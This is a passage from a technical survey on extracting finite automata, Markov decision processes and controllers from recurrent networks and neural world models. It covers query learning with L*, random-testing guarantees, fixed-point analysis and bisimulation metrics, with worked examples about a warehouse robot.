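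On a larger set of 54 random languages, the extraction finished with exactly the target language in 36 cases. In one other case, it stopped too early and accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

Interval partitioning did far worse on the same networks. Even with two intervals per hidden number, the smallest network had 2^50 cells, about 10^15. The search did not finish in 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines it left often had more than 60,000 states. These machines covered almost none of the strings of length 1,000, because the paths left the explored part. They were often more than 99 per cent accurate on the strings they did cover, but this may only be because nearly every vector had its own cell.

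The comparison with random sampling used the language of balanced parentheses with the letters a to z between them. No finite automaton can recognise this language, since it would need to count to any depth. A network trained on about 44,700 strings classified all of them correctly. L* proposed a series of automata, each correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample added one more level. In 400 seconds, the parallel walk reached depth 8 for both a GRU and an LSTM, while random sampling reached depths 2 and 3. The automata extracted from the GRU agreed with it on 99.98 per cent of its training strings using the walk, and on 87.12 per cent using sampling. Random strings are almost never balanced and deeply nested, so sampling rarely finds the counterexamples L* needs.

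The walk also found an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted. Such errors were common. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. But within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which has an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

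For anyone who wants to verify a network, finding these errors may be more useful than the automaton. The automaton that L* proposed here after 178 seconds had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. When a network has learned a messy approximation of a simple rule, a faithful automaton has to reproduce the mess. For the same reason, a network trained on simple lists in JSON, a common data format, gave a 441-state automaton, although the intended rule needs only a handful of states.

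### Testing with random strings

Random sampling does have one advantage, which is a guarantee. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed that a learner can replace each equivalence query with a batch of random tests. If the hypothesis and the teacher agree on the whole batch, the learner stops. If they disagree on a string, that string becomes the counterexample. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the size of the batch at the i-th query as

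n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

Here ε is the largest error rate the learner will tolerate, and δ is the allowed chance of stopping on a hypothesis with a higher error rate. If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings, the chance that n independent samples all miss the errors is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). The formula for n(i) makes this chance at most δ/2^i, so the sum over all queries is at most δ.

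For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 369 test strings at the first query and 993 at the tenth. If it then stops, we can be 95 per cent confident that the automaton and the network disagree on at most 1 per cent of strings. This bound applies only to strings drawn from the same distribution as the test strings.

Suppose a world model predicts a collision for one in 10,000 randomly drawn action sequences, and the extracted machine omits collisions. The machine would pass a test of 993 sequences about 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee would still hold, since the machine is wrong on far less than 1 per cent of sequences, but a model checker would report that no collision is possible. Setting ε below 0.0001 would help, but the tenth query would then need about 100,000 sequences. It may be better to draw test sequences from a distribution in which near misses are common.

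One can also use the hypothesis to choose the tests, an approach known as model-guided conformance testing. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, combines this approach with active learning. A typical test follows a known path to one of the hypothesis's states and continues at random from there, so it can reach states that purely random strings would rarely visit.

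Some learning algorithms also rely on these tests more than others. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with KV, another query-learning algorithm. KV needs one round of learning for each state, while L* needs fewer rounds and depends less on testing. But KV adds states gradually, which makes stopping early easier when the network's behaviour does not fit any finite automaton.

Tests that need only the network's accept or reject decision also work for transformers, which have no single hidden state to partition. da Silva and Yovine use them to learn grammars that can match brackets at any depth. An earlier method for such grammars assumed, without checking, that the network rejects every badly formed string. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the learner that kept this assumption produced a machine with two states. When da Silva and Yovine let the learner query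 badly formed strings too, the machine grew to as many as 53 states, because the transformer accepted some of those strings. An automaton extracted from a world model can miss the model's errors in the same way if the builder queries only action sequences that a sensible robot would take.

### Querying a world model

A world model predicts observations instead of accepting or rejecting sequences. To query it, the program resets it to a starting state, feeds it a sequence of actions, and records its predictions. The natural finite model for this behavior is a Mealy machine, an automaton that produces an output at every step. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) describes the machine's transition function as taking a state and an input and returning an output and a next state. For the warehouse robot, the inputs might be "fast" and "slow" and the outputs "corridor", "dock"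 and "collision". L* works much as before, except that each table cell holds predicted outputs instead of yes or no.

A neural world model is a convenient teacher because a program can reset it exactly and simulate any number of crashes. The number of queries depends mainly on the number of states. L#, a more recent relative of L*, needs on the order of kn² + n log m queries for a machine with n states and k inputs, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. With 5 actions and 1,000 states, the first term alone is 5 million.

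The algorithm also needs finitely many outputs, so someone must first sort the predicted observations into categories. Even then, longer and longer action sequences may keep revealing new states, much as the parentheses network kept revealing deeper levels of nesting.

Many world models predict probabilities, and for these the automaton to learn is a finite Markov decision process (MDP). *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) adapts L\* to this case. Its example is a faulty coffee machine that, after a coin and a button press, produces coffee with probability 0.8 and resets with probability 0.2. Each query gives a history of actions and outputs that ends in an action, and the answer is the probability of each possible next output. Two histories lead to the same state if they end in the same output and every continuation gives the same probabilities.

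The learned MDPs are deterministic in a limited sense. The output that follows an action can be random, but the current state, action and output together determine the next state. Without this condition, the learner could not infer the current state from the history of actions and outputs.

In practice, the learner estimates the probabilities by running the system many times, but a world model that outputs a probability for each next observation could supply them directly. The learned MDP converges to the correct one as the number of samples grows, but convergence alone doesn't guarantee how close it is after a given number of samples. According to *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), a recent research agenda still lists as an open challenge whether guarantees like Angluin's are possible for approximate learning of quantitative systems, such as those with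 probabilities.

Alergia, an older algorithm, learns from a fixed set of recorded runs instead of sending queries. It arranges the runs in a prefix tree and counts how often they follow each branch. It then merges nodes whose futures are not statistically different and turns the counts into probabilities. Its extension IoAlergia handles actions and so produces MDPs.

Suppose the tree has two "corridor" nodes. From the first, 100 runs drove fast, of which 88 reached the dock and 2 crashed. From the second, 20 runs drove fast, of which 18 reached the dock and none crashed. Chance could easily explain the difference, so Alergia merges the nodes and estimates a collision probability of 2 in 120, or 1.7 per cent. But even if the true risk at the second node were 10 per cent, 20 runs would pass without a crash about 12 per cent of the time. The merge would then hide the more dangerous corridor,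 and model checking could not recover the distinction.

In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) apply IoAlergia to continuous control tasks with a method called CASTLE. It takes the states from recorded runs of an agent, reduces their dimensions, and clusters them with k-means. IoAlergia then learns an MDP over the clusters, splitting a cluster into several states where its futures differ. A probabilistic model checker computes the policy most likely to succeed in this MDP. CASTLE runs that policy in the environment, adds the new data, and relearns the MDP, repeating until the policy reliably solves the task.

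The resulting MDPs were accurate enough to solve four standard tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. In the landing task, the policies scored as well as or better than deep reinforcement learning. A finite model can therefore retain what a controller needs to succeed, but its failure probabilities may still be wrong, since the data come mostly from policies that aim to succeed. CASTLE learns from the environment itself, though the same procedure could use runs generated by a neural world model.

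### Continuous inputs, partial observation and robots

L* needs a finite alphabet, but a robot's steering angle can take any value in a range. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) labels each arrow of the automaton with a range of values instead of a single symbol. Their method extends Merrill and Tsilivis's state merging to a prefix tree in which an arrow might cover every input from 1.4 to 3.4.

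The method's automata agreed perfectly with the networks on all seven Tomita languages and on seven new versions that read real numbers. However, the new languages depend only on whether each number lies between −10 and 0 or between 0 and 10. Once the inputs are divided at zero, the task is nearly the same as with two letters, so the harder problem of finding the right ranges remains. The extracted automaton is guaranteed to accept every recorded string that the network accepted, but it may wrongly accept or reject other strings.

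Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extract policies for much larger problems. Because the agent in a POMDP sees only observations, not the underlying state, a good policy needs memory. Their system, Lexpop, trains a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning, records its behaviour, and fits a finite-state controller to the recordings. The controller has a few memory states and chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities. The model checker Storm can then compute the controller's exact value on the known POMDP.

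Lexpop can build the controller either with Alergia or by training a second network whose memory must pass through a layer that selects one of N memory states, where the user chooses N. After training this network, Lexpop runs it on every combination of memory state and observation and records the resulting action and memory probabilities. The number of codes that Koul and colleagues' bottleneck can produce grows exponentially with the number of units, whereas this network can have at most N memory states.

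The table compares these controllers with the neural policies and with SAYNT, a leading planner that works directly from the model. The first three rows show the probability of success, and the last shows a reward, where higher is better.

| Problem | States in the POMDP | Neural policy (simulated) | Controller from Alergia | Controller from second network | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
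| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −48.2 | −51.5 | −48.7 | −36.9 |

The controllers in the table have only three to six memory states on average, so these tasks seem to need little memory. The proof covers the extracted controller, while the neural policy's value is still an estimate from 512 simulated runs. The lack of a proof for the network is less of a problem here than it was for Weiss and colleagues, because one can deploy the controller and discard the network.

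Lexpop also tackles a harder problem, finding a single controller that works across a family of related POMDPs, judged by its worst-case performance. On one problem, the controllers fell further behind the neural policy as it improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the second network keep continuous memory, it matched the original policy, so the loss came from restricting the memory to a few states.

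Query learning is also difficult with robots, because recorded demonstrations can't be queried about new sequences. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts L* to work without a teacher. The method clusters camera images and joint positions into symbols and trains a recurrent network to summarise each history as a vector. To answer a membership query, it finds histories with similar vectors in the recordings and returns what happened next. For an equivalence query, it checks whether the candidate machine has a path that fits each test demonstration.

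The extracted machines are readable. One for inserting a peg has an arrow back to an earlier state, which lets the robot retry after a failed attempt. In three tests on real robots, policies built around such machines succeeded 88 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 59 to 76 per cent for π0.5, a large general-purpose robot model. All of these percentages match a whole number of successes out of 17, so each probably comes from only 17 attempts.

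A proof about one of these machines would still establish little about the robot. The machine supplies only a rough action at each step, and a neural network that no one has abstracted adds a correction. Many combinations of state and input also never occur in the demonstrations, so the machine has no transitions for them.

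## What do fixed points and linearization reveal about a recurrent network?

Clustering and query learning both build an automaton from a sample of what a network does. Fixed-point analysis instead uses the update rule h' = F(h, x) to find where the hidden state stops changing. A vector h* is a fixed point for the input x if F(h*, x) = h*, so a network that reaches h* stays there for as long as x continues. If nearby hidden states move towards h*, then h* can store a memory, so it is a natural candidate for a state of an automaton.

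### Searching for fixed points

Running a network until it settles finds only the fixed points that attract their surroundings. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a search that finds the others as well. It minimises

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²,

which is half the squared length of the step the network would take from h. This is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. Because q can have many separate minima, the search starts from many hidden vectors that the network visited while doing its task.

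A small displacement d from a fixed point becomes approximately Jd one step later, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to h at that point. This approximation is the linearization of F. Along each eigenvector of J, the displacement is multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue. It shrinks if the eigenvalue's modulus (its absolute value, or its length if it is complex) is below 1 and grows if the modulus is above 1. A fixed point is stable if every modulus is below 1. A saddle attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others.

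The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies this reading. If no eigenvalue has modulus exactly 1, the network behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation in some neighbourhood of the fixed point. The theorem does not give the size of that neighbourhood.

### The one-neuron memory

For h' = tanh(2h + x), the Jacobian at a fixed point is the single number 2(1 − h²). With no input, the fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0 and about ±0.958. The Jacobian at 0 is 2, so 0 is unstable. At ±0.958 it is about 0.17, so each step removes roughly five-sixths of a small disturbance. These two stable points are the memories, and 0 is the boundary between them.

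The linear approximation fails quickly away from the fixed points. Starting from 0.4, the approximation at 0 predicts 0.8 and then 1.6, which is outside the neuron's range, while the neuron goes to 0.66 and then 0.87.

A constant input moves the fixed points. At x = 0.5, the negative memory has moved from −0.958 to about −0.80, and the unstable point from 0 to about −0.59. They meet where the slope is exactly 1, at h = −1/√2 ≈ −0.707, which happens when

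x = arctanh(−0.707) + 1.414 ≈ 0.533.

Above this value, only the positive fixed point remains, and the neuron ends up there from any starting value.

If every input stays between −0.5 and 0.5, a neuron that starts at −0.958 never rises above −0.80, even if the input is 0.5 at every step. The two-state machine is then correct for settled memories. Assigning states by the sign of h alone can still fail, since an input of 0.5 moves a weakly negative value such as −0.1 to 0.29.

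Stronger inputs require more states. With a constant input of 0.6, the neuron takes 12 steps to get from −0.958 to a positive value. It slows down around −0.74, where each step is only about 0.034, because the input is only just strong enough to remove the two fixed points. Researchers call this slow region a ghost. If the input stops after 11 steps, the neuron returns to its negative memory, but after 12 it keeps the positive one. An automaton has to count the inputs to predict this.

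### Memories, saddles and slow points

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. A pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three input lines sets the corresponding bit, and the network must hold it until the next pulse on that line. Searching from 600 hidden vectors, they found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each combination of bits. Another 16 are saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two have four unstable directions and no obvious use.

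To see what the saddles do, Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened the pulse that flips one bit. As the pulse grew, the network's path came closer to a saddle, until it crossed to the other memory. The result resembles a finite-state machine, with the eight memories as states and the pulses as transitions between them. This reading assumes the network has time to settle between pulses.

A network can hold a memory without a true fixed point if the task is short. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it received, which requires storing two real numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where q is small but not zero, and only two true fixed points. The hidden state drifted along the sheet over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, while a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds. This drift matters for a property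 such as G ¬collision, which covers every future step, because two slow points that look like separate, permanent states during a trial may eventually lead to the same place.

### Networks that keep a running total

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found a one-dimensional version of this sheet in networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three sets of reviews, and for each kind the search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lie along a curve. The network adds up evidence by moving its hidden state along this curve, one way for positive words and the other way for negative words, while neutral words barely move it.

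The eigenvalues show how long the network retains the total. A disturbance along a direction with eigenvalue λ fades over about 1/|ln|λ|| words. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, disturbances faded over about 1,000 words along the slowest direction and about 100 along the next two, while the average review had about 175 words.

Adding up the contributions of individual words explains most of what these networks do. On Yelp, a classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4 per cent, against 95.1 per cent for the LSTM. On IMDB film reviews, it beat all four networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not find the mechanism by which the networks process phrases such as "not bad". Their linear approximation had an error of about 10 per cent after one step, but the errors accumulated over a whole review, and it classified reviews much less accurately than the network did.

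A small automaton cannot track a running total. Suppose each positive word adds 1, each negative word subtracts 1, and the network accepts if the total is above zero. Three positive words and two positive words must lead to different states, because if two negative words follow, the totals become 1 and 0, and the network accepts only the first. A similar test separates any other pair of totals. An automaton that tracks totals from −100 to 100 therefore needs 201 states, and if the input can be any length, it needs infinitely many.

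Cutting the line into a few wide intervals gives a smaller machine, but its transitions may not reflect small steps. If a word moves the network's state by a tenth of an interval, nine out of ten evenly spaced starting points stay in the same interval. A majority vote then maps the interval to itself, so the machine never moves, however many such words arrive.

### Training a linear approximation with the network

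A collection of fixed points does not specify which one to linearize around at each moment. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, addressed this by training the approximation together with the network. Their method, JSLDS, adds a small second network that takes the approximate state a and returns a nearby point e. With the reference input set to zero, the next approximate state is

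a' = e + J(e)(a − e) + K(e)x,

where J(e) and K(e) are the derivatives of F with respect to the hidden state and the input. Training penalises the distance between e and F(e, 0), which pushes e towards a fixed point, and the distance between a and the real hidden state.

On a three-bit memory task, JSLDS followed the network through whole trials with much less error than the standard method made when predicting one step at a time. But training JSLDS and the network together changed the network. Its fixed points differed from those of a network trained alone, and joint training also changed the fixed points when Smith and colleagues started from an already trained network. As with Koul and colleagues' bottleneck, the result describes the modified network. JSLDS also does not produce a finite model, because e can vary continuously.

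### Networks made of exactly linear pieces

Some networks need no approximation. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs is exactly linear until one of them switches on or off. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, use M hidden units but give only P of them a ReLU. The on/off patterns divide the hidden space into at most 2^P regions, each with its own linear rule z' = Wz + b. If I − W is invertible, the only possible fixed point for that rule is

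z* = (I − W)⁻¹b,

and it counts only if z* lies in the region where the rule applies.

Recording the pattern at each step turns a path through the hidden space into a sequence of symbols. Brenner and colleagues prove that a path converges to a fixed point exactly when its symbols eventually stop changing, and to a cycle exactly when they eventually repeat. The proofs assume that paths stay bounded and that no eigenvalue in any region has modulus exactly 1. The second assumption excludes a perfect line attractor.

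The regions also form a graph, with an arrow wherever the network can move from one region to another. A model checker could search this graph, but if some of the network's paths go from region A to region B and others go from B to C, the graph contains the route A, B, C even if no single path takes it.

These networks are dynamics models trained to continue a recorded time series, so they are closer to world models than classifiers are, although they have no actions. On two standard chaotic systems, Lorenz and Rössler, they recovered the simplest known piecewise-linear descriptions. Larger networks can have enormous numbers of linear regions. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses 50 ReLUs, which allow 2^50 activation patterns, but trained networks tend to visit only a small fraction of them.

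*From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) gives a lower limit on the number of linear regions a network needs. If a network has Q isolated fixed points, each inside a region where I − W is invertible, it needs at least Q regions, because the linear rule in such a region has only one fixed point. It therefore needs at least log₂ Q ReLUs, rounded up. For example, replacing tanh in the one-neuron memory with a function that clips values at −1 and 1 gives three linear pieces, with fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. The limit counts the unstable point at 0, although an automaton needs no state for it.

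Small networks of this kind are hard to train directly, so Tamura and Tanaka start with ten ReLUs and remove them by turning them into linear units. Each removal merges the regions on either side of that ReLU's switching point. Their program tries different orders of removal and abandons any that would merge two regions with fixed points. It then retrains each promising smaller network from the original's weights, replacing the ReLUs gradually and using the original as a teacher. The table shows how often this produced a minimal model, compared with training a small network directly.

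| Task | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic Chua system, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
| Chaotic Chua system, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chaotic Chua system, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Chaotic Dadras system | 0% | 15% |
| 2-bit memory | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit memory | 29% | 78% |

A reduced network may have the right number of fixed points in the wrong places. On the Dadras system, only 22 per cent of the true fixed points had a sufficiently close match. The reduced networks were also generally less accurate than the original networks, and retraining sometimes rearranged the transition graph.

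### Finding the boundaries between memories

Stable fixed points can serve as the states of a machine, but finding them does not identify the region of hidden space that belongs to each state. That region is the fixed point's basin, the set of vectors that eventually lead to it. The boundary between two basins is typically the stable manifold of a saddle, which is the set of vectors that lead to the saddle. In the one-neuron memory without input, this boundary is the single point 0.

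*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle et al., 2025) traces these boundaries in piecewise-linear networks. Near the saddle, the boundary is flat and spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have modulus below 1. The algorithm samples points on this piece, runs the network backwards to carry them into neighbouring regions, fits a new piece to them there, and repeats.

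For a network with 15 hidden units trained to choose between two options, the two stable points were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so disturbances of similar size could flip either choice. For a 25-unit model of a nerve cell, the distances were 1.2 for the resting state and at least 2.3 for the cycle of regular firing. Someone building an automaton could use these distances to estimate how large an input each state can withstand.

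Running the network backwards requires that every hidden vector have exactly one predecessor. Eisenmann and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for models of most physical systems, and they add a training penalty that encourages it. The cut-off version of the one-neuron memory violates this requirement because every value above 0.5 goes to 1. Networks that discard old information may violate it too. In chaotic systems, a boundary can also fold into a fractal that no finite set of pieces describes.

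### Noise, missed points and changing inputs

Some networks behave like finite machines without having a fixed point for each state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few unseen states and emit symbols. The networks received random noise as input and reproduced the symbol statistics well. Without noise, each network settled at a single fixed point, which would suggest a machine with one state.

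With noise, the network's hidden state moved around closed loops, lingering in slow regions and jumping quickly between them. Even these slow regions did not always match the model's hidden states. When Torre and colleagues increased the number of states in a chain-shaped model from two to five, the network did not add slow regions. It represented the finer distinctions by changing how its output depended on position along the loop.

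The search for fixed points starts from sampled hidden vectors, so it may miss a stable point that the network enters only in rare circumstances. An automaton built from the results would then have no state for that behaviour. For piecewise-linear networks, an algorithm can locate fixed points and cycles exactly, but Eisenmann and colleagues still list undetected saddles as a limit on the boundaries they can recover.

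Changing inputs are a more basic problem for world models, because each fixed point is defined for one constant input and the action may change at every step. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input, and found that the corresponding fixed points existed only while that input was present. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) describes the usual procedure as first studying the fixed points under constant input, then examining how changing inputs affect the dynamics.

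A network can be stable under each action separately but unstable when actions alternate. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, (u, v). Action A changes it to (2v, 0), and action B changes it to (0, 2u). Each action has only zero eigenvalues, and repeating either one twice brings any state to (0, 0). But starting from (1, 0) and alternating B and A gives (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0), and the state grows without limit.

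## When do two states count as the same?

For a string classifier, L* has a clear criterion: two prefixes may share a state if the network answers alike after every continuation. Bisimulation is the corresponding criterion for an MDP, where outcomes are random and the action can change at every step. A bisimulation sorts states into classes so that any two states s and s' in the same class satisfy, for every action a,

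r(s, a) = r(s', a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s', a) for every class C.

Here r is the immediate reward, and P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state lies in class C. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. Because their probabilities of moving to each class must also match, the condition covers every sequence of actions, including the alternating sequences on which fixed-point analysis fails.

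*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) shows how brittle exact bisimulation is, using an example with four states and one action. In warehouse terms, s and t are two corridors. Each leads either to u, a parking bay that gives no reward, or to v, a charging dock that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the robot stays wherever it ends up. If both corridors lead to the dock with probability 0.5, they are bisimilar. If the probability for t is 0.51, or even 0.5000001, they are not, and the definition treats them as no more alike than the dock and the parking bay. A world model learns its probabilities from data, so two of them will almost never match exactly, and exact bisimulation would merge almost no states.

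### A distance instead of a yes or no

Ferns and colleagues replace the relation with a distance between states:

d(s, s') = max over a of [ (1 − γ)|r(s, a) − r(s', a)| + γ W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | s', a)) ].

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other, where d(x, y) is the distance from x to y. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with all distances at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge.

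The table does this for the two corridors, with γ = 0.9 and dock probabilities of 0.5 for s and 0.51 for t.

| Pair | First pass | Second pass | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| bay u, dock v | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| corridor s, dock v | 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.55 |
| corridor s, bay u | 0 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| corridor s, corridor t | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

The first pass compares only rewards, so v is at distance 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from the other states. In the second, the distance between u and v becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The corridors have equal rewards, but turning one's next-state distribution into the other's means moving 0.01 of probability from u to v, over a distance of 0.1, so the corridors are 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0009 apart. In the limit, the distance between u and v solves d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so it is 1, and the distance between the corridors is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009, which makes them nearly the same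 under this metric. The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar.

The distance also limits how much the states' optimal values can differ, where a state's value V* is the discounted sum of rewards under the best policy:

(1 − γ)|V*(s) − V*(s')| ≤ d(s, s').

The corridors are worth 4.5 and 4.59, and 0.1 × 0.09 is exactly 0.009, so here the bound is tight.

One can build a smaller MDP by choosing a few seed states, merging every state within ε of a seed, and averaging the rewards and transitions. In the simplest bound, the merged state's value differs from the original by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². For the corridors this bound is 1.8, but merging them changes each value by only 0.045. A sharper bound in the same paper, based on average distances within each cluster, is 0.45.

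The metric is slow to compute. After n passes the remaining error is at most γⁿ, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes 44 passes at γ = 0.9, and each pass solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. The total work grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of states, or about 10^12 operations for 1,000 states before counting the other factors. Ferns and colleagues also define a metric that ran 100 to 10,000 times faster in their tests, but on a 25-cell grid with γ = 0.9 it jumped abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them. Their *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extends the theory to continuous states, but computing a distance for every pair is infeasible when the states are camera images.

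### Bounding the metric with prediction errors

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, avoid computing the metric at all. They train an encoder φ together with a latent model that predicts the reward and the next latent state. Let L_R be the largest reward error over all states and actions, and L_P the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of next latent states. They prove that

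d(s, s') ≤ [(1 − γ)K_R / (1 − γK_P)] · ‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖ + 2[L_R + γL_P K_R / (1 − γK_P)].

K_R and K_P limit how fast the latent model's rewards and transitions can change as the latent state changes. With a K_P of 1.1, for instance, one step can increase the distance between two latent states by up to 10 per cent. The bound implies that two states with nearby codes are nearly bisimilar if the prediction errors are small. It does not imply the converse, so the encoder may give equivalent states distant codes, which would make an abstraction larger than necessary but not wrong.

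The bound is very sensitive to the stretching factor K_P. With γ = 0.9, K_R = 1, K_P = 1 and both errors at 0.01, two states with identical codes are at most 0.2 apart. Raising K_P to 1.1 gives a bound of 1.82, which is useless because no distance exceeds 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem requires K_P to be below 1/γ, about 1.11 here. Gelada and colleagues call this requirement relatively strong, and note that it becomes unnecessary when every episode ends after a limited time. The one-neuron memory h' = tanh(2h + x) has K_P = 2, since it doubles small differences around its boundary, so the theorem applies to it only if γ is below 0.5.

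Training also cannot minimise a worst case over states it never sees, so it minimises average errors on visited states (the local losses that Delgrange and colleagues use). Gelada and colleagues leave open whether the link to bisimulation still holds for these average errors. Their experiments assume deterministic transitions, which reduces the Wasserstein distance to the distance between two points.

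One test used 32-by-32-pixel images of an agent running around a circular track. The two-number latent state recovered the agent's position much better than an autoencoder did. When the environment had four identical tracks, the encoder mapped matching positions on all four to almost the same code. An abstraction should merge states this way, provided the tracks are identical in everything that matters. Adding the two prediction losses to a standard game-playing agent improved its scores on nearly all of 60 Atari games.

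### Training distances to match the metric

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), an algorithm published in 2021, works on the distances directly. It trains the encoder so that the distance between two codes equals a bisimulation distance. Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical for a robot with continuous controls, so DBC uses an on-policy version that averages over the actions of the current policy π:

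d_π(s, s') = |r_π(s) − r_π(s')| + γ W(P_π(· | s), P_π(· | s')).

Training penalises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation for pairs of recorded states. The left side is the distance between the two states' codes, and the right side uses a learned latent dynamics model for P_π.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, list three ways DBC departs from the theory. First, its dynamics model predicts a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and it replaces the 1-Wasserstein distance used in the proofs with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has a simple formula for Gaussians. Second, it measures the distance between codes by adding up coordinate differences but uses straight-line distance inside the Wasserstein term. Third, it uses learned dynamics instead of the true ones. Each change violates the conditions of the proof that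 a unique metric exists. The Gaussian also fits poorly with safety questions. If driving fast leads to the dock 98 per cent of the time and to a collision 2 per cent of the time, a single bell curve would blur the two outcomes together.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong go on to show that the embedding, meaning the whole set of codes, can fail in two opposite ways. If c_R and c_T are the weights on the reward and transition terms, no two states can be further apart than

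[c_R / (1 − c_T)] · (the largest reward difference under the current policy).

If the robot earns a reward only at the dock and its untrained policy never gets there, every reward is 0. The correct on-policy distance between any two states is then also 0, so the encoder can reach a perfect score by giving every state the same code. The policy then can't tell states apart and may never find the dock. The original metric avoids this problem because it is defined over all actions, including those that would reach the dock.

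The codes can also grow without limit. The learned dynamics model may predict next codes that are further apart than any the encoder produces. Those predictions raise the target distances, the encoder spreads its codes to match, and the predictions spread further. In a pole-balancing task that gave a reward only within 1 per cent of the usual range of angles, DBC's codes exploded and its training diverged.

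To prevent explosion, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong project every code and prediction onto a ball whose diameter is the largest distance the theory allows. To prevent collapse, they add a curiosity reward for reaching states that the dynamics model predicts badly, and train the codes to reveal which action led from one state to the next. On the pole task, projection alone matched soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that uses no metric. When irrelevant noise was added to the observations, SAC failed too, but the combined method solved the task. In a noisy task where a car must rock its way up a hill, every method without the curiosity reward scored near zero.

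### Newer metrics and a large comparison

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, prevent collapse differently, by replacing recorded rewards with samples from a reward predictor whose uncertainty cannot fall below a fixed minimum. They prove that distances then stay above zero on average, even where all rewards are zero. This keeps the codes apart and gives the encoder a training signal. However, where all rewards are zero, the guaranteed separation comes from the predictor's noise, so it is not evidence that the states differ.

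Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to the on-policy metric itself. In their example, the policy picks at random between two actions in each of two states. One action gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1, but the rewarded action is different in each state. The average reward is 0.5 in both states, so the metric gives a distance of 0 even though the policy acts differently. They propose averaging the gap between sampled rewards instead of taking the gap between averages, which gives 0.5 here, and letting training adjust the weight on the future. But comparing the first state with itself, using two independent samples, also gives 0.5. A positive value therefore no longer shows that two states differ, which makes the metric harder to use for deciding which states to merge.

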